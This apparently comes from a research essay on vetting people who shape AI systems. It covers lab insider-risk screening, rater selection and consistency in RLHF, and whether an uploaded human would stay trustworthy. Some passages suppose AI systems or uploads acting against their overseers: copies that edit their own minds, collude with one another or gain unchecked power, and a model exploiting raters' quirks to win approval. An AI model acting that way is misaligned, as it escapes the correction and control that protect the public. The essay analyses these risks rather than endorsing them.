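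Even if the allegations are true, it isn't clear what vetting could have found. The messages prosecutors describe date from 2025 and 2026, so they may have begun after OpenAI hired the suspect. It is legal to know a prince, and job offers from abroad are normal for AI engineers. OpenAI identified the suspect internally, and a hidden camera allegedly filmed him checking the device.

Former staff had complained for years that OpenAI's security was lax. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, states that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on. Some staff who raised this with leaders concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive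 work under strict controls. In August, before the arrest, it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one person familiar with the matter.

Companies are also hiring people who used to catch spies. The next table shows how many people they hired for counterintelligence roles, using figures from *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

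| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Managers usually vet their staff, so the people with the most power may get the least scrutiny. Nvidia's experience suggests that hiring won't fix this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his position in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised. A former FBI officer told Fortune that companies need a way for others to intervene when the boss won't listen.

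### Five levels of trust

The most detailed plan for vetting AI staff is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff at leading laboratories. SL5 (Security Level 5) means protection that might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. The draft would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to the most powerful models and to critical infrastructure.

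| Level | What the employee accepts | Added vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring | A disclosure form modelled on the SF-86 |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | None specified in the draft |
| 4 | Giving notice of travel, a second person's approval for critical operations | Interviews with the employee and referees about character and reliability |
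| 5 | Special rules for guarding model weights, restrictions after leaving | The same interviews |

The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Only level 5 staff could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough on its own. A company can't search intelligence files, so it may need the government's help.

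The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form voluntary partnerships with AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't specify what officials would look for or whether an employee could challenge the result.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains why companies might accept vetting. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to shut out its own foreign employees until the department lifted the restrictions at the end of June. By one 2023 estimate, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad. The article argues for judging individuals by their contacts and conduct instead of excluding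 people by nationality, and for reserving the closest scrutiny for the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards.

### Does anyone check for cruelty?

No leading AI company has announced that it screens staff for callousness, sadism or other dark traits. Job interviews may touch on a candidate's values, but candidates can rehearse their answers. The SL5 interviews about character come closest, but they are still only a proposal. They are meant to keep secrets safe from foreign governments, so "character" mostly means that an employee won't steal, leak or sabotage. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security singles out foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Screening for these would catch some spies but wouldn't show whether someone enjoys hurting people.

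The draft SL5 levels would also miss templates, because they depend on what a person can access. A template might never use a computer at the laboratory, so she could be placed at level 1 with the catering staff, even though her copies might later run the systems that level 5 protects. Raters would usually be at a low level too, but that is more reasonable because a company can check their ratings and outvote them.

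In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) suggest treating AI systems as possible insiders because, like people, they vary in trustworthiness and can do harm with the access they get. An upload would be such an insider, with a character that came from a person. A laboratory should therefore vet that person for the most sensitive job that any of her copies might do.

### What the law lets a company ask

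Most private employers in the US can't screen applicants or staff with a polygraph the way the CIA does. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids it, and also covers devices that claim to detect lies from stress in the voice. The government is exempt, and can test contractors' staff for some national security work. A private employer can still ask an employee to take a polygraph after a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect her, and the test works best in this kind of investigation.

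Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't require a medical test before offering someone a job. It can require one after making a conditional offer, provided it tests everyone entering that kind of job. For existing staff, the test must be job-related and necessary for the business. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* that the MMPI, a widely used questionnaire, was a medical examination because it could reveal mental illness, although the company had used it to assess personality.

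Questionnaires about ordinary traits such as honesty usually don't count as medical. A company could therefore probably give applicants a D questionnaire early, but would have to wait until after an offer for a clinical assessment of psychopathy. That order suits a laboratory that wants to save the expensive assessment for its finalists.

Calling a candidate's former colleagues raises a different problem in California, where most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence,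 because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of herself.

In a character check, a former flatmate may say less if the law lets the candidate read the report and she might guess who was speaking. But the law also lets a harmless candidate find out that somebody has lied about her, which a secret file would prevent. A laboratory could avoid most of these legal duties by having its own staff make the calls, but they are the people most likely to want a favourite volunteer to pass. Just Security suggests that Congress could override such state rules for a few sensitive AI jobs. A narrower change would let an independent reviewer see the whole report and let the candidate see everything except what identifies the witnesses.

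Nuclear power offers a precedent for an exception. Federal rules require the private companies that run American nuclear power stations to have a psychologist assess people before letting them enter protected areas alone. A similar rule for templates would affect very few people, and laboratories would not each have to decide how intrusive their screening may be.

Employment law may not cover templates. A volunteer who lets a laboratory scan her brain isn't obviously applying for a job, and a person who will be dead before her copies start work can't easily be an employee. If the law doesn't apply, the laboratory could ask her almost anything she agreed to answer, and she might have no legal right to see what it wrote about her.

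## Does screening raters improve what models learn from them?

AI companies screen many of the people who rate their models' answers. They test whether a candidate writes well, follows instructions and rates answers as the company would, but they don't test for dark traits. This screening might improve a model by keeping out careless raters, or it might just make the model agree more closely with its makers.

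### Exams for raters

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive requests. The researchers graded the replies and compared the flags and rankings with their own, using 75% agreement as a flexible cutoff.

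Meta's exams were longer. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four of them:

| What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | The same preference as Meta's team on more than 26 |
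| Replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Chalkidis (2025) points out in *Decoding Alignment* that these tests concern people who write example answers, and that it isn't clear whether people who only compared answers also had to pass them.

A callous person could pass all of these exams by knowing what a considerate reply looks like, much as someone could fake a questionnaire by knowing which statement sounds kind. This is acceptable in an exam meant to find competent writers, but passing it is little evidence of a candidate's character.

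### Agreement with whom?

Screening raters by whether they agree with the researchers works well when a question has a right answer, because a rater who disagrees about arithmetic is probably wrong. On a question of values, a rater who disagrees may just have different values.

Suppose half of all applicants share the researchers' view of how bluntly a chatbot should refuse a dubious request. These like-minded applicants match the researchers on 85% of test questions, and the others match on 70%. On a 42-question test with a pass mark of 80%, about 83% of the like-minded applicants would pass, but only 8% of the others. Like-minded people would make up 91% of the raters, so the training data would show near-consensus on a question that split the applicants evenly. The same test would favour callous raters if the researchers were callous.

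In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they are aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also hired a separate group of raters from the same agencies without giving them the screening test. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters.

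In another check, the researchers split their screened raters into five groups and trained a reward model on four of them. The model correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters it had learned from. So it had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared, rather than the quirks of a few people.

This suggests that the screening test may not have made much difference. But the unscreened group only judged models that others had trained. To find out whether screening improves a model, OpenAI would have had to train a second model on the unscreened group's choices and compare the two.

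It would also need someone other than the raters who trained the models to compare them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. Callous raters, for example, would probably give excellent marks to a model they had trained. Those marks would show that the model had learned to please them, perhaps by exploiting their quirks, but not that their preferences were good.

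### Experts and AI judges

Companies have since become less open about how they choose raters. Chalkidis surveyed documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that most of the detail came from the early documents. OpenAI's documents on its models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added nothing about hiring raters, and those on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen gave no information about it.

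Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer it calls Katya. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV. To take the job, she then had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software.

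Katya joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose model she was training. Mercor then offered her a second job evaluating conversations with a chatbot. The introductory call was due to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

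Neither a background check nor monitoring software would reveal that someone with a clean record is callous. The written criteria deserve more attention than Katya's personality because they affect many answers and a reviewer can read them, as with the principles in a constitution.

Many people who do this work seem to need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI. This fits the idea that rating doesn't particularly attract people who want power.

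For some tasks, companies no longer use human raters. Chalkidis quotes Meta as saying that most of the training data for Llama 3 was "model-generated". *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when an AI may replace human raters, and tries it on six models. Such a test compares the AI with human raters, so if those raters share a bias, an AI with the same bias will look like a good replacement.

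### Three jobs with one name

Whether a company should select raters for agreement depends on what it wants from them. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public.

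| Role | Whom to choose | What the designers should do if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who would decide as the designers would | Overrule the raters |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Take the raters' view as a reason to change their minds |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Treat the raters as better informed about the community |
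| Authority | A random, representative group | Normally accept the result |

Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first row. Anthropic's 2022 work on training from human feedback is closer to the evidence model, because the company mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few who produced very poor data. When an AI does the rating from a written constitution, the principles extend the designers' judgment, but the AI interprets them using what it learned from a large body of text.

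Raters can't represent the public if the company dismisses those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that a company could also use the claim that its raters speak for the public to appear less responsible for a model's behaviour than it is.

The case for screening raters' characters also depends on their role. If raters only extend the designers' judgment, a callous but obedient one does little harm, and the designers' own characters matter more. If raters supply evidence, the case for screening depends on the question. A cold-hearted doctor may be an excellent judge of drug doses but a poor judge of what would hurt a frightened patient. If raters have authority as members of the public, rejecting those with unwelcome personalities undermines the reason for consulting the public. Coyne recommends dividing the work into separate questions. A company could then ask doctors about drug doses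 and a representative group about what is offensive, without requiring either to agree with its researchers.

### Asking the same question twice

A rater can pass every exam and still have no settled opinion about the answers she is rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such unsettled judgments are common in the data companies use to train models. They draw on decades of survey research in which people readily gave opinions on subjects they had hardly considered, then gave different ones when asked again months later.

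They studied two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM is less clear, at 20% of 683 pairs in the main analysis but about 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold.

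In 44 of the PRISM cases, a rater gave different scores to the same reply. One person scored a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases offered no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, the rater probably had different considerations in mind each time. For example, a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Most of the rest looked like careless reading. The researchers couldn't ask the raters, so these explanations are their interpretations.

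PluriHarms compared pairs of requests that differed in wording. For three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to essentially the same request, reworded. The comparison used only seven pairs, so the percentages could be quite different for other topics.

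To measure consistency across a whole subject, the team sorted the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They used three language models to assign the themes and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of her ratings

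A rater's ratio is the variance, or spread, of her ratings within a theme divided by the average variance of random groups with the same number of ratings. If her ratings on self-harm have a variance of 300 and the random groups average 600, her ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random. Most people's ratios averaged below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

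The ratio can make careful raters look inconsistent, because requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question about self-harm from a request for instructions will have widely spread scores, while one who gives 100 to anything that mentions self-harm will look perfectly consistent.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

People with ratios below the median rated requests as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. The abstract presents this gap between the two halves as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

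Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everybody, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. These 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 requests, so the 18.6% may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts. Removing half the raters at random would presumably have changed some too.

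Even 11% would matter to a company deciding what its model should refuse, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. The more consistent raters were also stricter, so a model trained only on their ratings might refuse more requests, both dangerous and innocent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

A company would save money if it could spot inconsistent people before hiring them. The team tried to predict the ratios of 97 PluriHarms raters from their age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, online experience and three psychological factors. Each had at most a small effect. By the team's estimates, about half of the remaining variation came from the theme and only about 11% from lasting differences between raters. So even a perfect test of people's traits would leave most of the inconsistency unexplained.

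This result provides little evidence about malice, which the study didn't measure. Traits that don't predict whether a rater contradicts herself might still predict which answers she likes. A rater who always chose the crueller reply would be perfectly consistent. If a company gave consistent raters more weight in training, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest it could, she would have more influence on the model.

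The inconsistent raters were more lenient about harm, but they weren't necessarily callous. A rater may judge a question about self-harm harmless to answer because she thinks the person asking needs help.

### Raters under stress

Working conditions might also change raters' judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long periods of stressful or distressing work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Labelling violent or abusive material for part of the week might affect how raters compare ordinary answers, or the answers they compare might themselves be distressing.

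In their formal version, the reward model learns an average of raters' preferences across different states. Suppose rested raters choose a measured reply over an instantly comforting one 60% of the time, and strained raters choose it 30% of the time. If raters make half of their judgments under strain, they choose the measured reply only 45% of the time overall. As with any shared bias, hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't help.

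Nobody has tested this hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no results. One sign they would look for is a model that validates a user's feelings very quickly and strongly before giving any advice. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who rank answers.

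If strain from the work changes raters' judgments, a test before hiring would miss the problem because the strain comes later. Asking a rater the same question twice would also miss it if she was strained both times. The company could instead have raters judge the same comparisons just after a holiday and again after a long run of disturbing material. If their preferences shifted, the company could change the working conditions without rejecting anybody.

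### Checking answers instead of people

Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks that a company could mix into a rater's ordinary work:

| Check | What a change of answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Repeat an item later | She has no settled preference |
| Reword an item without changing its meaning | She is reacting to the wording |
| Swap the order of two answers | She is choosing by position |
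| Ask about related items | She has no coherent view of the subject |

These checks can't detect differences in interpretation, so a company has to ask raters what they mean by a word like "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may still rate consistently.

Checks for callousness would need different items. A company could plant comparisons in which one reply is kinder and otherwise no worse. Suppose ordinary raters choose the kinder reply 80% of the time and callous raters choose it 70% of the time. If the company flagged anyone who chose the kinder reply in 148 or fewer of 200 comparisons, it would catch about 91% of callous raters and wrongly flag about 2% of ordinary raters.

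That looks far better than a questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but it assumes that everyone in each group has the same tastes. If individual rates varied around their group's average with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the check would catch about 76% of the callous raters and wrongly flag about 16% of the others, which would make it roughly as accurate as the questionnaire.

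The check also works even if a rater is faking. A callous rater who can't tell which comparisons are planted has to answer them all well, like a police officer who can't tell which temptations are staged, so the company still gets the ratings it wanted. This wouldn't work for a template, because the company uses only a rater's answers, whereas a template's copies would go on acting after the checks had stopped.

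Checking has to cover enough of the work to be useful. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each InstructGPT comparison, so no other contractor could outvote that person. A company could send a random sample of comparisons to a second rater without paying for everything twice. At Meta, reviewers had to approve each written answer before the company used it for training. They corrected small faults and rejected answers that needed major changes.

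Exams are still a cheap way to turn away people who can't do the job before they produce thousands of bad ratings, while a personality test would add much less.

But exams and planted questions depend on the judgment of whoever writes them. If a company's reviewers enjoy flattery as much as its raters do, flattering answers will pass every check. The company could recruit a second group through a different agency, without testing them for agreement, and have them judge a sample of the same comparisons. Its staff could then examine the comparisons on which the two groups disagreed.

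## Would a trustworthy person stay trustworthy as an upload?

Even if a laboratory found a template who was honest, kind and sane, copying her would be safe only if four things were true:

1. The tests and background checks were right about her.
2. The upload has her character.
3. That character holds up in conditions she has never lived in.
4. Later copies, and copies of those copies, don't drift away from it.

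Screening helps mainly with the first premise. In the earlier illustration, the 80% test cut the chance of choosing a dangerous person from 4.5% to 1.2%. Nobody knows how many decent people would become dangerous as powerful uploads, but suppose one in ten would. The total risk would then be 14.1% without the test (1 − 0.955 × 0.9) and 11.1% with it, so the test would remove only about a fifth of the risk. If the figure were one in a thousand, the test would remove most of the risk, cutting it from 4.6% to 1.3%.

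### A copy that learns differently

A perfect emulation would have her character by definition, so the second premise is a claim about engineering. Since a wiring map isn't enough, the engineers would have to fill the gaps, perhaps by training the unknown parts of the model until the whole upload worked well. Those parts could still work differently from the corresponding parts of her brain.

An upload might seem just like the original person to friends who talk to it for an hour, but learn from experience differently than she would. After a year of work, it could have become a very different person. To find that out, the laboratory would have to watch how the upload changes, which takes much longer than checking that it remembers her childhood.

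### How much people change

Adults' personalities are fairly stable. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. Over about seven years, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54 for college-age people, 0.64 for people around 30 and 0.74 for people between 50 and 70. This makes an older person a somewhat safer choice to upload than a student.

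With a correlation of 0.74 between kindness scores seven years apart, someone who first scores two standard deviations above average will probably score between 0.2 and 2.8 standard deviations above average the second time. Test error causes some of that range. If the test has a reliability of 0.85, the correlation between people's true levels of kindness is about 0.74/0.85, or 0.87.

These correlations measure whether people keep their place relative to others. If uploading made everyone equally more callous, the ranking wouldn't change and the correlation could still be perfect. So even a very high correlation couldn't show that uploading is harmless.

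An upload could also live much faster than a human. At a thousand times human speed, she would live seven years in about two and a half days and 70 years in less than four weeks. If each seven-year period changed her independently, with a correlation of 0.87 between her character at the start and end, the correlation with her original character after 70 years would be 0.87 to the tenth power, or about 0.25. Living people probably change less because their genes, habits and families tend to pull them back, but an upload might have no family around her and might be able to edit her habits.

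### Power over other people's money

Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt challenges the third premise. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested this warning in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by giving Swiss business students real power over one another's pay. The first experiment randomly assigned 162 of 478 students to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with one or three followers, who had no say.

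By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. Leaders could instead give up 10 points to make their followers better off, or gain 50 points while their followers lost a total of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from their followers.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The next table shows how many leaders took extra money at their followers' expense. The figures for the first experiment are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the second are simple percentages.

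| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Only half of the original result replicated. Leaders with more options again made more selfish choices, but leaders with more followers didn't. The effect of having more options also stopped being statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders behave better when they might know whom they are hurting. That is possible, but the result is still fragile because it depends on excluding those 14 people.

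In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave power to people who had just said how a leader should use it. Only about 3% of the participants said a responsible leader would take the selfish option, and the leaders learned this before they started. Each of the 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third.

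Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The rest broke their own stated rule for a dollar each time, or three dollars with the fourth option.

The leaders had also taken an honesty questionnaire several weeks earlier. Those who scored higher on honesty started out less selfish, but the team found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of extra power. With 168 leaders, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a laboratory should be wary of assuming that a candidate who scores well on honesty would respond better to more power.

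Power had more than twice as much effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone, but that is a poor reason to test candidates' hormones. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* reports that, in a large group of young adults, testosterone had no detectable relationship with how much money people shared in a similar game. That study didn't give some people more power than others, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it makes a simple link between testosterone and selfishness less likely.

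### Changed or revealed?

Power may have made these students more selfish, or it may have given students who were already selfish a better opportunity to act selfishly. A good enough screening test could detect the trait before a person gains power, but only if the trait is already there rather than created by power.

Much of the effect seems to reveal leaders' existing character rather than change it. The fourth option paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish one, and a person whose character never changes might refuse one dollar but take three. In the replication, 25% of leaders with three options took the selfish one. Of those with four options, 29% took the same one and another 22% took the new, more profitable one. Most of the increase in the Swiss team's second experiment also came with the fourth option. The estimated probability that a leader would be selfish in all five decisions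 rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, which could have been chance, and then to 39% with the extra option.

There is some evidence that power changes people too. Before leaders in the replication divided the money, they answered questions about three unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal dose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to general principles of justice than leaders with one, by about half a standard deviation. This difference remained when the team added the excluded leaders back into the analysis. Mead (2018) examined whether gaining power also makes people feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others, especially if they have high testosterone.

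Bendahan and colleagues suggest a better experiment. A leader would keep facing exactly the same decision about one follower while gaining power over other people. If she treated that follower worse, a bigger temptation couldn't explain it. Taking the extra power away to see whether she recovered would also be worthwhile, since a template's copies might get power and never give it up.

### When someone is watching

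Many other experiments on power are weaker, because the participants never have any. Researchers ask them to remember a time when they were in charge, then measure their behaviour. In the first two studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, both preregistered, methods of this kind didn't even make people feel significantly more powerful. Lammers and colleagues acknowledge that others have failed to replicate effects found with this method, and suggest that it works only on people who find the memory easy to recall.

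Reviews that pool many studies don't settle how power affects behaviour. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning other people's respect, is associated with less. Judging by its title, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on helping others.

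That average may hide two opposite effects. Power raised helpful behaviour by 0.75 of a standard deviation when other people could see what participants did, but seemed to lower it by 0.37 when nobody could, though that decrease could be due to chance. This should worry screeners, because being watched would make a candidate given some authority during a trial look better than usual.

The finding needs checking, though. Zhu and colleagues could classify the behaviour as visible or hidden for only 23 of the 106 results. For several of the hidden ones, they list a negative effect with an entirely positive confidence interval, so either the effect or the interval must have the wrong sign.

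*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a much larger review covering 269,534 people, found that power goes with more attention to rewards, better moods and less inhibited behaviour. A kind person might help more freely once she stops worrying about what others think. But much of what people call good character consists of inhibitions, and a template may not know how much of her own kindness depends on them.

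### What a good record is worth

A clean record is weak evidence because most people have reasons other than kindness to behave well. Suppose 95% of decent people reach 45 without any serious misconduct on record, and 70% of dangerous people do too, because they fear the police or losing their jobs. By Bayes' rule, a clean record would then lower the chance that a candidate is dangerous only from 4.5% to 3.4%. If the dangerous people were patient and calculating, and 90% of them had clean records, the chance would fall only to 4.3%.

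One reply is that a good person's behavior doesn't depend on the police. She returns a lost wallet when nobody is looking, and would presumably still do so if the police disappeared. The Swiss experiment offers some support for this. Of the 67 leaders who had rejected the selfish option before gaining power, 13 never took it afterwards, although they were anonymous and faced no punishment. A laboratory should look for people like them.

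The most useful evidence would come from people the candidate has already had power over, such as patients, prisoners, junior staff or an elderly parent. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay that proposes imitating one person from the outside, mentions that its writer half-seriously practises for life as an upload by not squashing insects. A laboratory could reasonably count a lifetime of such habits in someone's favour. But a nurse who is gentle with helpless patients still has a supervisor, and her power over them ends with her shift, whereas an upload might have neither limit.

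The essay *3. Uploading* argues that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens' interests well, but concedes that they may be a biased sample. Most of them sought power, and many fought for it, so it is hard to tell how much of their behavior came from having power and how much from the kind of person who wants it. A modest person picked by lottery might do better than Stalin, but someone whose copies could run an economy should have to meet a higher standard than that.

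### Conditions no one has lived in

Tests of a living person can't reproduce some of the conditions an upload would face. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience a ten-minute phone call with her sister as nearly a week. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane, but says a competent project would avoid this.

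Isolation is known to harm prisoners. An upload might escape loneliness by talking to her own copies, who would think as fast as she does. But they would also share her assumptions and grudges. If she began to believe that ordinary people were slow and foolish, perhaps no one who thought as fast as she did would disagree.

Copying could strain her in a different way. A woman who wakes up as the four-hundredth copy would clearly remember her husband and house but have no claim to either. If the laboratory made her work constantly without pay, she might conclude that she owed it no loyalty. The original could have sincerely agreed to all of this and still misjudged how it would feel.

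Copying also multiplies rare failures, even if her character never changes. Suppose she gives in to one serious temptation in 100,000. If she faces 1,000 such temptations in an ordinary life, there is about a 1% chance that she will ever give in. A thousand copies, each facing one temptation a day, would face 365,000 in a year and give in three or four times on average.

An upload's ability to edit her own mind might be more dangerous than any of this. She could begin by switching off tiredness to finish urgent work, then reduce the guilt that distracts her from a hard decision. She might have good reasons for each edit, but by the tenth, the previous nine would have changed the person approving it. A living candidate can say where she would stop, but she can't know whether she would still agree after the first few edits.

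Finally, there might be no one powerful enough to resist her. Laws and police work when people have roughly similar abilities. *3. Uploading* argues that having human desires is very different from wanting what is best for other humans, and that even the best uploads would need a more intelligent AI to police them. It also argues that we can't count on a virtual palace to satisfy a powerful upload. Dictators who already have palaces usually want obedience and admiration too, and they rarely retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to do so safely.

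### When copies compete

The fourth premise could fail even if no individual upload became worse. Part of the case for screening rests on the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of an economy run by uploads. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argues that employers would copy the most productive uploads again and again, so most of the population might descend from fewer than a thousand people. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses the book and notes that even one fast upload could become a vast population.

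In such an economy, any trait that gets an upload copied more often will spread. Suppose 1% of a template's copies have become slightly more ruthless, through experience or editing, and customers copy them 10% more often than the others. If they keep the trait when copied, their odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each round:

rounds until they are half the population = ln(99) / ln(1.1) ≈ 48

That would take four years with a round every month, or seven weeks with a round every day. The laboratory could check any single copy against its parent and find almost no difference. Selection could equally favour honesty, if customers can recognise it and will pay for it.

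In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) describes how copies might resist drift. Copies that share the same aims could trust one another unusually well and might accept being deleted for the good of the group. They could also regularly replace themselves with a saved version whose loyalties they had already checked.

This would preserve a good template's character, but also any undetected flaws. Copies could be loyal to each other without being kind to anyone else. A highly disciplined group could outcompete more scrupulous rivals and treat outsiders badly.

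Competition could also push uploads away from being human. In the discussion below *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one reader imagined a company that employs only faithful uploads and a rival that gives its minds enormous memories and the ability to split and recombine. The rival would probably win. The author replied that governments could ban reckless changes, or that uploads might find ways to improve themselves while keeping their values. Both are possible, but choosing a kind person to upload would not bring about either one.

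Another reader pointed out that his own values had changed over the past ten years, and that a faster copy would presumably diverge sooner. The author answered that people usually endorse how their values have changed. But the endorsement comes from the changed person. An upload who had become callous might see her former kindness as naive, so the laboratory could learn very little from her approval.

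### Are selected uploads safe enough?

In the same 2025 discussion, a reader and the author argued about whom to upload. The reader objected that some humans are so cruel or fanatical that a perfect upload of them would be as dangerous as a rogue AI. He mentioned preachers who seemed pleased that Hell exists, and feared that someone like that might build one. The author replied that this risk was much smaller than the present risk from unaligned AI. He also wanted to upload more than ten people, so that the decent ones could restrain the rest.

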